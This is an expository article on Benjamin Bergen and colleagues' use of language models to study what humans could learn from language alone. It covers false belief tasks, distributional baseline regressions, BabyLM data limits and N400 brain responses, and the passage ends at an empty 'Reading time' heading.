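# Benjamin Bergen on what language models show about learning from language alone

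## How a language model tests what can be learned from language alone

Benjamin Bergen is a professor of cognitive science at the University of California San Diego, where he directs the Language and Cognition Lab and studies how people get meaning from words and sentences. UC San Diego's profile, *Ben Bergen*, describes his work on whether comprehension depends on a person's own experience of the world and how far it depends on statistical regularities in language. In his 2012 book *Louder Than Words*, he argues that comprehension depends on experience. Going by the publication list on his page, *Benjamin K. Bergen*, many of his papers since about 2020 have used language models to study the role of statistical regularities, often with Sean Trott, Cameron Jones, James Michaelov or Tyler Chang as lead author.

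Those papers examine how much of a given human ability a learner could acquire from exposure to language alone. One such ability is working out that someone is mistaken about where an object is. Children might be born with a mechanism for it, develop it through dealing with people, or pick it up from hearing others talk about what people think and know. Researchers cannot test this by raising a child on language alone, but they can train a language model that way.

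### How a language model learns

A language model is a system trained to assign probabilities to words given the surrounding text. In the most common kind of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words and pieces of words. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this step across all the training text.

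The earliest language models only recorded how often one short run of words followed another. Trott, Jones and colleagues explain in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) that modern models represent words as points in a space with many dimensions, which lets them handle sequences that never occurred in their training text. A mechanism called attention relates the words of a passage to one another, so "bank" is represented differently beside "river" than beside "loan".

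Such training offers only distributional information, the statistical patterns of which words occur with which others. "Tea" and "coffee" occur with many of the same words, so a model that tracks these patterns will treat them similarly. The idea that these patterns carry meaning is called the distributional hypothesis. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, trace it to work by Harris and Firth in the 1950s.

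The basic measure that researchers take from a model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context)

Less probable words have higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and a word with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

### Two tests

Suppose a short passage tells how Mira leaves her keys in a drawer and Tom moves them to a bag. In one version Mira watches him do it. In the other she is out of the room. Both versions end "Mira looks for her keys in the", and both people and a model have to supply the next word. For the model, the researcher computes the log-odds of the two places:

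log-odds = log P(drawer | passage) − log P(bag | passage)

This is the surprisal of "bag" minus the surprisal of "drawer". A positive number means the model gives a higher probability to "drawer", which is where Mira would look if she had missed the move.

One test asks whether the model responds to the experimental condition at all, which here is what Mira could know. Over many such passages, the researcher fits a regression:

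log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × condition + controls + error

In their GPT-3 study of false beliefs, Trott and colleagues controlled for which place the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, since a language model might be biased towards one of those. To test the condition, the researcher drops it from the regression and checks whether the fit gets worse. If it does, and β₁ has the predicted sign, the language model is sensitive to the condition.

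A model pretrained only to predict text has no body or social life, and its architecture has no built-in concept of people or beliefs. Its sensitivity must therefore come from distributional information and a general-purpose learning procedure. So a learner can develop at least that much sensitivity without a dedicated innate mechanism or experience outside language. Anyone who holds that either is necessary must answer this counterexample.

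The other test, distributional baseline analysis, brings in the human answers. It compares two regressions, where logit p stands for log(p / (1 − p)):

Without the condition: logit P(person answers "drawer") = γ₀ + γ₁ × log-odds + controls

With the condition: logit P(person answers "drawer") = γ₀ + γ₁ × log-odds + γ₂ × condition + controls

If the second fits no better than the first, the language model's scores already account for the condition's effect on people. If it fits better, the language model's predictions leave part of the human effect unexplained, which is called a residual effect. A 2022 study of affordances, the actions that objects make possible, was an early use of the method.

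In an invented example, the model gives "drawer" and "bag" a probability of 0.3 each, whether or not Mira watched, so its log-odds are zero both times. A hundred people read each version, and 80 answer "drawer" when Mira was away but only 20 when she was there. A regression on the log-odds alone has the same input for both groups, so its best prediction is 50 percent for each, while adding the condition lets it predict 80 and 20 percent. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, the usual measure of improvement, is about 77, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. If the model's log-odds had instead been 1.39 when Mira was away and −1.39 when she was there (four to one for "drawer", then four to one against), they would have predicted 80 and 20 percent by themselves, and adding the condition would not have improved the fit.

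A residual effect means that the model's scores do not match people's answers, passage by passage, closely enough to make the condition redundant. A model with milder preferences than people's can still pass, because the coefficient γ₁ can stretch the model's scale. In this example, log-odds of 0.1 and −0.1 would work as well as 1.39 and −1.39.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compare the size of the human effect with the sizes of the effects in 41 openly available models. Language statistics could in principle account for a human effect within the models' range, but not for one larger than every model's, at least on the evidence of that sample.

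### What success and failure can show

A language model's success shows that distributional information can be enough for some learner, but leaves open whether people learn that way. A failure is weaker evidence that the information is insufficient, because a model with a different design or training text might succeed.

Trott and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2022 paper that "other mechanisms are also responsible" for the human ability, but in the discussion they limit this claim with "at least insofar as those statistics are reflected in GPT-3". Their method supports only the limited claim, as their own data show. They also ran smaller versions of GPT-3, and the smallest performed no better than chance. A researcher who had only the smallest to work with would have wrongly concluded that nothing about false beliefs can be learned from language. By 2026, Trott and colleagues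 had softened the claim, writing that human reasoning about mental states "might well depend on other factors".

### The amount of language

The most obvious objection to a model's success is that models get far more language than people do. Trott and colleagues estimate that a child is exposed to 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times the higher ten-year figure. The gap has since widened. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the under 100 million words a person encounters by the start of adolescence with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

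Wilcox and colleagues accept that a model's success can serve as an existence proof, but only if the model has no crucial advantage over people. They think a fair test requires, at a minimum, that the model see no more examples of the phenomenon than a human learner typically would. They also worry that text collected from the internet may well include linguistics and cognitive science textbooks that spell out the patterns a researcher wants to test.

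Trott and colleagues had two replies. The first is that children hear language in a rich social setting, which may let them learn more from each word than a model can. The second is that size may substitute for data, so a very large network might manage with less text. They estimate that the adult human neocortex has about 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, though they call the comparison problematic. Later evidence does little to support the second reply. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two families of models at successive points in their training. The Pythia models had at most about a tenth as much training text as the OLMo 2 models, and they stayed at chance on false belief passages whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite having more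 training text. Success required both a larger model and more text, and it first appeared after orders of magnitude more language than a person meets in a lifetime. These results don't refute the second reply, because none of the networks comes anywhere near the size of a brain.

The direct way to meet the objection is to train models on about as much language as a child receives. Since 2023, an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge has asked entrants to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track. Its standard grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measures how often the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Wilcox and colleagues, who organised the first challenge, report that the best entries scored within a few percentage points of people on tests of this kind.

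*BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) went beyond such pairs by testing eight BabyLM entries on particular constructions, such as the "day after day" pattern, in which the two nouns must match. For the "upon" version of the pattern, the best model gave the required noun an average probability of 81 percent, even in combinations absent from its training text. The same model could barely distinguish idiomatic from literal uses of a phrase. Individual idioms are rare, and a learner probably has to encounter each one to learn it.

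In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are less impressed. The best BLiMP score they found was 86 percent with 100 million words and 81 percent with 10 million, against a human level of about 90. Scores dropped sharply on the rarer sentence patterns that have driven the debate over whether grammar is innate, and one widely used design scored barely above chance on forming questions. They also doubt that the training is as childlike as the word count suggests. Most of the models train on the same text three to ten times, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech addressed to children. Changing the share of such speech had no consistent effect on scores, which they take as a sign that models and infants learn differently. They conclude that the results neither prove nor disprove that a learner can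 acquire syntax without an inborn bias towards it.

Models trained on child-sized amounts of language show even weaker results outside grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on a test of world knowledge stayed close to chance. In one prize-winning entry, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at understanding what speakers imply.

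Small training sets are also a problem because, as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out, a model trained on so little text produces probabilities that mostly reflect its built-in biases (its architecture, training procedure and random starting values). Unless there are independent grounds for thinking that people share those biases, the probabilities are weak evidence about people. Researchers therefore have to choose between a model trained on far more text than a person encounters and one whose output depends more on how it was engineered than on the language.

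The objection that models train on far more text than a child encounters applies most strongly to claims that models succeed, and for belief reasoning it remains unanswered. The extra text makes evidence of failure more convincing, because lack of text is a poor explanation when a model trained on thousands of childhoods' worth of it still falls short of people.

### Noise in the model's scores

A model's failure is imperfect evidence that something cannot be learned from language alone, even when the model is trained on more text. The model's log-odds are only an estimate, with some error, of the predictions that language supports, but distributional baseline analysis treats them as those predictions.

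Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how measurement error can undermine this kind of reasoning. Swimming pool deaths rise on days when ice cream sells well, because both follow the temperature. In their simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and it disappeared when they controlled for recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, a correlation of 0.33 remained. The spurious link appeared in 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions.

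Put the model's log-odds in the place of the heat ratings and the danger is plain. Suppose that people's answers depend entirely on an expectation they have learned from language. Let b be the strength of that dependence, d the correlation between the expectation and the experimental condition, and a the reliability of the model's score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects the expectation. In an ordinary linear regression with standardised variables, the condition then gets a coefficient of

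b × d × (1 − a) / (1 − a × d²)

With b at 0.8, d at 0.7 and a at 0.5, the condition's estimated effect is 0.37, even though the condition has no influence of its own. The estimate falls to zero only if the score is perfectly reliable or the condition is unrelated to the expectation. The human regressions are logistic, so the exact figures would differ, but the problem is the same.

Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse, because a larger sample is more likely to detect the spurious effect that remains. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with a respectable reliability of 0.8, the false positive rate rises from 7 percent with 30 observations to 25 percent with 30,000, even though they assumed much weaker correlations for the larger sample.

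Using 41 models instead of one helps in part. If a residual effect remains with every model, the quirks of a single model can't explain it, though a defect shared by all 41 could. Trott and colleagues ran the regression separately for each model, so none of the results corrects for error in the scores. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate a measure's reliability and adjust for it. Scores from many models on the same passages would be well suited to this kind of analysis.

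### Training on more than text

The argument also depends on the model having learned from language alone. That was roughly true of early systems but not of today's strongest ones. Wulff and Mata describe how developers tune models with human feedback, reward them for solving problems, and add images, audio or video to the training data. If such a system succeeds, any of these may be the reason. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, which measure whether people can tell a model from a person, used tuned systems such as GPT-4. Those systems suit that question better than the question of what can be learned from language alone.

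In 2022, Trott and colleagues left out models tuned with human feedback because such tuning arguably adds a signal beyond language statistics. But their main analysis used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow people's requests, and this raises much the same worry. When the researchers had the models complete the false belief passages, the tuned version got 73.4 percent right and the largest untuned version got 60.4 percent. Some of the success in the main analysis may therefore come from the tuning.

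Later evidence on the effect of instruction tuning is mixed. Trott and colleagues found that tuning did not reliably predict accuracy among the 41 models once they accounted for size, and an untuned OLMo 2 model ranked at the top alongside tuned OLMo 2 models. Rivière and colleagues followed that same untuned model through its later training and found that tuning markedly improved performance in the condition they consider most diagnostic of belief reasoning. Both teams chose openly available models partly because outsiders cannot check what a closed commercial system was trained on, including whether its training data contained the test passages.

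### Different routes to the same behaviour

Even if a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters, with no tuning, matched human answers perfectly, that would not show that people learn as it does. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people might use an inborn capacity to produce behaviour that models learn to imitate from text. People who write stories already reason about beliefs, and they have their characters look for things where they last left them. A model can learn this pattern from text without anything like the process that produced it.

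The close fit between language models and brain recordings does not settle whether the brain also learns by predicting the next word, though some researchers have taken it as evidence for that view. Trott and colleagues cite work by Antonello and Huth in which representations learned for other purposes, such as translation, predicted brain responses about as well.

A more demanding test compares how children and models learn, as well as what they end up learning. If they relied on similar mechanisms, they should acquire words in a similar pattern. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that the models acquired words in very different ways from children.

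## Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Psychologists disagree about whether the ability to recognise other people's mistaken beliefs is innate, social or learned from language. According to the language account, children learn about minds from verbs such as "know" and "believe", from the structure of conversation, and from sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Studies of children link this kind of language to better reasoning about beliefs. But Trott and colleagues point out in their GPT-3 study that such studies do not show how much of this ability a child could learn from language alone.

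The usual measure is the false belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. As in the story of Mira's keys, someone moves an object while its owner is away. A child fails the task by expecting the owner to look in the new place. According to the Cognitive Science Society, children typically develop the ability before age five.

### Sean's book

Trott and colleagues wrote twelve new stories of this kind, so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Then Anna comes in. In the true belief version, Sean watches her move the book to the basket before he goes to the kitchen. In the false belief version, she moves it while he is in the kitchen. Either way, he comes back wanting to read more. The last sentence is "Sean goes to get the book from the" or "Sean thinks the book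 is in the", with the final word missing. The right answer is "basket" if he saw the move and "box" if he didn't.

The sweater lets the story mention the basket as often as the box. The researchers also varied which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last. These two features, Sean's knowledge and the wording of the last sentence each have two settings, so every story has 16 versions and the full set has 192 passages. A model that always named the last place mentioned, or always named the book's real location, would score 50 percent.

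GPT-3 scored 74.5 percent, and its log-odds shifted in the right direction with the character's knowledge. For comparison, the researchers recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had each read one passage and type one word. They kept the answers of 613 people, who scored 82.7 percent. GPT-3's log-odds did not fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Adding that knowledge to a regression that already included the log-odds clearly improved its predictions (χ² = 30.4, where χ² is twice the gain in log-likelihood).

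The eight-point gap in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because the researchers excluded nearly half the participants. Most of those excluded (513 people) had failed at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and end of the story. In a looser exploratory analysis that kept everyone who had named one of the two places, people scored 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3.

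There are good reasons to prefer the stricter figure. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests inattention or bots, and psychologists usually assume that adults find this task easy. But the check also excludes people who read the story and lost track of it, whereas GPT-3's score still includes the 14 percent of passages on which it failed the same check. The residual effect is more reliable than the accuracy gap, because careless answers are more likely to hide an effect of the character's knowledge than to create one.

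GPT-3's instruction tuning may explain some of its success. But it does not weaken the finding of a residual effect, because GPT-3 still did not fully account for people's answers even though it had learned from more than text prediction.

### Six tests instead of one

Psychologists often treat reasoning about beliefs as part of "theory of mind", the broader ability to reason about other people's mental states. Tests of theory of mind correlate poorly with one another, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, therefore gave the same GPT-3 model six tests, together called EPITOME. The results for the false belief test come from the earlier study.

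| Task | GPT-3, % correct | People, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 74 | 83 |
| Recursive mindreading | 73 | 85 |
| Short story | 62 | 46 |
| Strange stories | 83 | 86 |
| Indirect requests | 50 | 62 |
| Scalar implicature, first experiment | 25 | 56 |
| Scalar implicature, second experiment | 45 | 72 |

GPT-3 did best at explaining characters in stories. The short story task uses Hemingway's "The End of Something", in which a couple break up and the reader has to infer what they feel. GPT-3 scored higher than people, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller against participants who, like GPT-3, had answered every factual question correctly. Those participants averaged 57 percent. In the strange stories task, participants explain why a character is sarcastic or tells a white lie. Raters who did not know that some answers came from a model scored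 GPT-3's about as highly as people's. Both tests are old enough that GPT-3 could have trained on them, but a check for contamination found no sign that it had.

The recursive mindreading task tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anne knows that Bob believes about Charlie. Participants read a story and pick which of two continuations fits it, with up to seven levels of embedding. People stayed above chance at all seven. GPT-3's accuracy declined after the fourth level and was indistinguishable from chance beyond the fifth. Its accuracy did not fall this way on control questions that nested other relations, such as sharing a biology class with someone's sister, so the length of the chain alone does not explain the drop.

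The indirect request task shows how accuracy can mislead. Someone says "it's cold in here" in a room with a broken heater. If the speaker doesn't know the heater is broken, the remark may be a request to turn it on; otherwise it is probably a complaint. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, which guaranteed a score of 50 percent. That was not significantly below the human score, but people's answers depended on what the speaker knew, and GPT-3's answers showed no significant sign of this.

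Scalar implicature is the inference from "some" to "not all". If David has looked at all three of his pizzas and says that some have cheese in the crust, the listener can infer that not all of them do. The listener can't infer this if David has looked at only two. GPT-3 often failed to draw the inference when David had looked at all three. People also made mistakes in the first experiment, where the wording may have been ambiguous, but in the second they behaved as the theory predicts.

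In all four tasks that varied someone's mental state (false belief, recursive mindreading, indirect requests and scalar implicature), GPT-3's predictions did not fully explain how that state affected people's responses. They explained very little in the false belief task, where the χ² for the effect of the character's knowledge was 31.7 without GPT-3's log-odds in the regression and 30.4 with them.

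At least some of GPT-3's failures don't extend to language models in general. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites two studies of GPT-4. Street and colleagues found that it did better than people at six levels of embedding, and Strachan and colleagues found that it did at least as well as people on tests that included indirect requests. However, GPT-4's training also included human feedback.

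### Forty-one open models

In the 2026 replication, which Bergen did not co-author, Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with openly available parameters on the 192 passages. Fourteen were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Average accuracy was only 56.4 percent, but the best models reached 74.5 percent, the same as GPT-3. OLMo 2 13B succeeded without tuning, which largely resolves the worry about tuning in the original study.

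None of the 41 models fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers, which was considerably larger than the effect on any model. The model whose log-odds best matched people's answers explained only 26 percent of the variation in those answers between passages. Seven additional models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, but they also left part of its effect on people unexplained.

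People were more likely to choose the object's original location when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "goes to get", whether or not the character had seen the move. Most models showed the same tendency, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks it's in the box" weakly implies that it isn't. A learner could learn this from text if people tend to use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs. Language statistics could account for the full size of this effect, which makes their failure to do so for the effect of the character's knowledge more informative.

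The same bias casts doubt on the best untuned model's success. Rivière and colleagues found that, at the end of its main stage of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B beat chance on false belief passages only when the last sentence contained "thinks", and scored below chance without it. They then changed the last sentence to refer to the character who had moved the object. In one story Marta moves wine from the garage to the fridge, so she knows where it is. In such passages, "thinks" still led the model to favour the original location, even though it could correctly name the character who had moved the object. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern across OLMo 2 models, with larger ones generally doing better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Some of the models' apparent success at tracking mistaken beliefs may come from a tendency to predict mistakes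 after certain words.

### Frontier models

The replication left out the strongest commercial systems, which now equal or beat people on tasks that require acting on another player's likely reasoning. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, they played an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer deciding whether to inspect. The program anticipates what the employee expects it to do. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players. GPT-4.1 earned less, but caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own.

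The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned about the player to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each opponent and outperformed people. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a 2026 paper, tested whether models could make another agent believe something by taking actions instead of talking. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, reports that GPT-5 outperformed the human group on this test too.

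These results provide little evidence about what can be learned from language alone, since GPT-5's training went well beyond predicting text. But they make it harder to use a model's lower scores as a reason to avoid asking what its success on such tests means.

### What a pass means

In the GPT-3 study, Trott and colleagues describe three possible readings of the results. The first, which they call the duck test, is that a model reasons about beliefs to the extent that it behaves as if it does, which is how researchers already use false belief tasks with infants and apes. The second, axiomatic rejection, is that a system with no body or social life cannot reason about beliefs, so if it passes, the test must be flawed. The third, differential construct validity, is that the test works for people but not for models, because the two may reach the same answer by different processes. Trott and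 colleagues attribute roughly this view to the psychologist Tomer Ullman.

The authors endorse none of them. They find persuasive arguments on every side and say that their evidence cannot decide the matter. They point out that axiomatic rejection has an obvious weakness, because no behaviour could ever count against it. The view that the test is valid only for people is easier to defend. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test of self-recognition, but that gives no reason to doubt the test when a child passes it. But Jones and colleagues note that people are also sensitive to language statistics and might be exploiting the same unintended cues as the models.

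Ullman's own evidence came from small changes to a standard story. In the story, a woman finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The correct answer to what she loves eating is jam, and GPT-4 got problems of this type right 90 percent of the time in a study by Michal Kosinski. When Ullman made the container transparent, so that she could see the ice cream, GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95 percent. He took such failures as a sign that models rely on shallow patterns.

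In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Cameron Jones investigated where the reasoning fails by adding one missing inference at a time. GPT-4 was right about 20 percent of the time on the transparent version, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Spelling out that anyone can see inside made no difference. Adding that the woman looks at the container raised accuracy to 40 percent, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90 percent. When she instead recognised what the label said, accuracy was only 27 percent, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the gain. GPT-3.5 improved much less, reaching 54 percent.

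The team concludes that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns but lacks a robust theory of mind. The first half seems right, since the altered stories were no closer to the standard ones than Ullman's were. But telling the model that she recognises the contents gives away most of the answer. GPT-4 had failed to infer that someone who looks at a thing usually knows what it is, and that inference is much of what a false belief task is meant to measure. This counts against giving GPT-4 full credit for the ability.

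Hu and colleagues point out that the human participants in Strachan and colleagues' study also did worse on altered stories, though still significantly better than the models. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the extra demands of the story rather than from reasoning about minds.

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, approached the question of process by comparing language models with a model that has beliefs built in. Suppose Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" Listeners tend to assume that Paul himself believes Julian does. The assumption is weaker if Paul says "think" instead of "know", and stronger if the listener has heard that Julian is Cuban and not German. The built-in model treats this as a listener reasoning about a speaker:

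speaker(question | b) ∝ exp(α × [ln literal(b | question) − cost])

listener(b | question) ∝ w × speaker(question | b) + (1 − w) × prior(b)

In these equations, b is the strength of Paul's belief that Julian dances. In the first line, Paul favours short questions from which a literal-minded listener could infer b, and α sets how strongly he favours them. In the second line, w is the probability that Paul is really asking about John's state of mind. If he is, Paul's choice of words reveals Paul's own belief. If he is asking about Julian's dancing, the listener relies on how likely it was to begin with that Julian dances.

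This model predicted human ratings better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. Its AIC, a measure of fit where lower is better, was 222, compared with 309 for GPT-4, the best of the three language models. Adding this model's predictions to those of any language model improved the fit, but adding a language model's predictions to this model's did not. Pan and Bergen suggest that explicit representations of belief might be necessary for this kind of inference.

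The comparison favored the built-in model, though, because researchers had set its three adjustable parameters using human ratings from a closely related experiment, whereas the language models were given only the instructions. Its advantage could come from that calibration rather than from having explicit beliefs. The built-in model also did worse than GPT-4 on "know" taken separately, where its ratings were too high and GPT-4's did not differ significantly from people's.

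A language model might also develop representations of belief without anyone building them in. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) looks for them inside models, using stories designed so that shortcuts such as copying or naming the most recent location fail. It attributes the separation between what a character believes and what is true to how the model routes information, not to separate stores for the two. Such evidence is needed to decide whether a false belief task measures the same thing in models as in people, but the paper covers only models.

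## Predicting and learning words

Language models account for human responses much more fully when the task is predicting words than when it is reasoning about beliefs. The main evidence comes from the N400, a brain response recorded through electrodes on the scalp as a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The N400 is larger when the context makes the word harder to predict. "He takes his coffee with cream and dog" produces a larger N400 than the same sentence ending in "sugar".

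Researchers have usually measured a word's predictability with the cloze task, in which people read a sentence with a word missing and fill it in. If 15 out of 30 people write "sugar", its cloze probability is 50 percent. The higher a word's cloze probability, the smaller its N400, and some studies have found a correlation of −0.9 or stronger. But unlike a pretrained model, which can draw only on text, people can draw on anything they know, so their cloze answers reveal little about where their predictions come from.

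### Models against people's own guesses

In *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021), Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen tested whether cloze probability or language model surprisal better predicts the N400. They used recordings that Mante Nieuwland and colleagues had made at nine British laboratories, where 334 people read sentences one word at a time. Separate groups of 30 people had done the cloze task. The researchers dropped every word that nobody in the cloze task had supplied. Keeping those words would have favoured the models, because only surprisal can rank them. They also dropped words missing from any model's vocabulary, which left 15,551 trials from 94 sentences.

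They tested eight models, each given only the text before the target word. GRNN and JRNN are recurrent networks, an older design that reads word by word and carries a summary forward. The other six are transformers, which are built around attention. The researchers converted cloze probability to surprisal too, then tested whether adding each measure improved a regression that already contained the other. The table gives the χ² for each addition. Values above 8 are significant after correction for the number of tests.

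| Model | Adding the model to cloze | Adding cloze to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GRNN | 0.1 | 23.1 |
| JRNN | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-2 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| BERT | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| ALBERT | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3 | 12.2 | 0.8 |

GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT explained variation in the N400, a brain response to words, that cloze (how often people guess a given word) missed. Adding cloze did not significantly improve on any of the three models. If the predictions behind the N400 drew heavily on knowledge that text lacks, people's guesses should have explained some variation that the models missed. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the brain system behind the N400 is more finely tuned to language statistics than researchers had thought. The amount of training text is also less of a problem here than in the false belief studies, because ALBERT learned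 from 3.3 billion words, about 30 times the higher estimate of what a child hears by the age of ten.

However, noise in the cloze scores gave the models an advantage. With 30 answers per sentence, the cloze score of a word that half of all people would choose has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The task also records only each person's first choice, which people make well after the N400 is over. The results are therefore evidence that surprisal is the more precise measure, but weaker evidence that knowledge from outside language plays no part.

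### Other influences on the N400

The N400 seems to depend on more than a word's predictability. Implausible words produce a larger N400, and words related to the expected word produce a smaller one, even when hardly anyone supplies them in a cloze task. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) asked whether surprisal could explain these effects as well. They recorded 50 people reading 125 sentence openings, each with four possible endings. "On his vacation, he got some much needed" could end in "rest", the most popular answer, or in "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". Endings like "relaxation" and "sun" had the same average cloze probability, 2.3 percent, and people rated them equally plausible. But the "relaxation" type produced a smaller N400 than the "sun" type, almost as small as the "rest" type.

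GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, plausibility ratings, or the similarity between the last word and the words before it. The researchers computed similarity from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it occurs with. Adding plausibility (χ² = 1.9) or similarity (χ² = 0.4) to a regression that already included surprisal did not improve it.

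The evidence on relatedness to the expected ending is less clear. Adding it to surprisal gave a χ² of 4.0 or 4.3, depending on the word vectors, which is significant for a single test but not after correction for multiple tests. The N400 differed from what GPT-3's surprisal implied mainly for endings like "relaxation", where it was smaller. The brain may activate the meaning of "rest" in advance, which would make any word with a similar meaning easier to process.

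*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) reviews five applications of the baseline method. It rates surprisal as fully accounting for an effect only in the case of the N400, where it gives that rating for the effects of cloze probability, plausibility and relatedness to the context. It adds that surprisal does not explain every reported N400 effect. One difficult case is "For breakfast the eggs would only eat", where "eat" produces no larger an N400 than it does after "For breakfast the boys would only". An earlier study of similar sentences found that surprisal from recurrent networks rose where the N400 did not. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* concludes that surprisal can predict brain responses to who does what to whom only if an "agent preference", a bias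 towards treating a noun as the one acting, is added.

A residual effect can also arise because the researcher assumes the wrong relationship between surprisal and the N400. Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, found that surprisal raised to the power of 0.6 worked best overall. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, it accounted for everything that surprisal and raw probability together explained. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in surprisal has only about four times the effect. A regression that is linear in surprisal will therefore mispredict the N400 for some words, and an experimental condition that correlates with those errors will appear to have an effect.

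### Peanuts, brakes and explorers

Word statistics alone don't seem to explain some N400 results. Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum gave Dutch readers a story about a peanut that danced, smiled and sang about a girl it had just met. After the story, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted". The usual explanation is that readers keep a situation model, a mental representation of the characters and their properties, and update it to treat the peanut as a living thing.

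In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) ran the experiment's 60 stories, each with both kinds of ending, through six Dutch language models. When the final sentence stood alone, all six gave the ordinary ending lower surprisal. When the story came first, the difference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two, both versions of GPT-2.

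An even simpler method also reproduced the reversal. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending and measured how close the average was to each ending. With two of the three sets of vectors, endings like "in love" were closer than endings like "salted" when the story was included. Averaging ignores word order, so it cannot represent who sang about whom. Words such as "singing" and "crazy" may be enough to make "in love" easier to process, regardless of how the reader imagines the peanut. Readers may still use situation models, but the peanut experiment is weaker evidence for them than it seemed. The researchers did not test whether surprisal accounts for the full size of the effect in individual readers' N400s.

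Models can also make wrong predictions because they favor related words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether 35 pretrained models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. Earlier tests had made this easy, because the possible event was usually also the typical one. The models did well when the choice was between a doctor and a stamp discovering the cure for a disease. In the hardest pairs, the possible event was unusual and described with an unrelated word, while the impossible event was described with a related one. For example, an explorer can give a car a parking ticket and a brake cannot, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On these pairs, every model scored at or below chance, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

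The human N400 shows a similar bias. After a passage about visiting an art museum, "waiting in a long painting" produces a smaller N400 than "waiting in a long toothbrush", though people asked to continue the passage are equally unlikely to offer either word. A model can therefore match this early brain response closely and still predict poorly what people think could happen. The result applies to the probabilities of pretrained models. An instruction-tuned model might well answer correctly if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

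### Reading time

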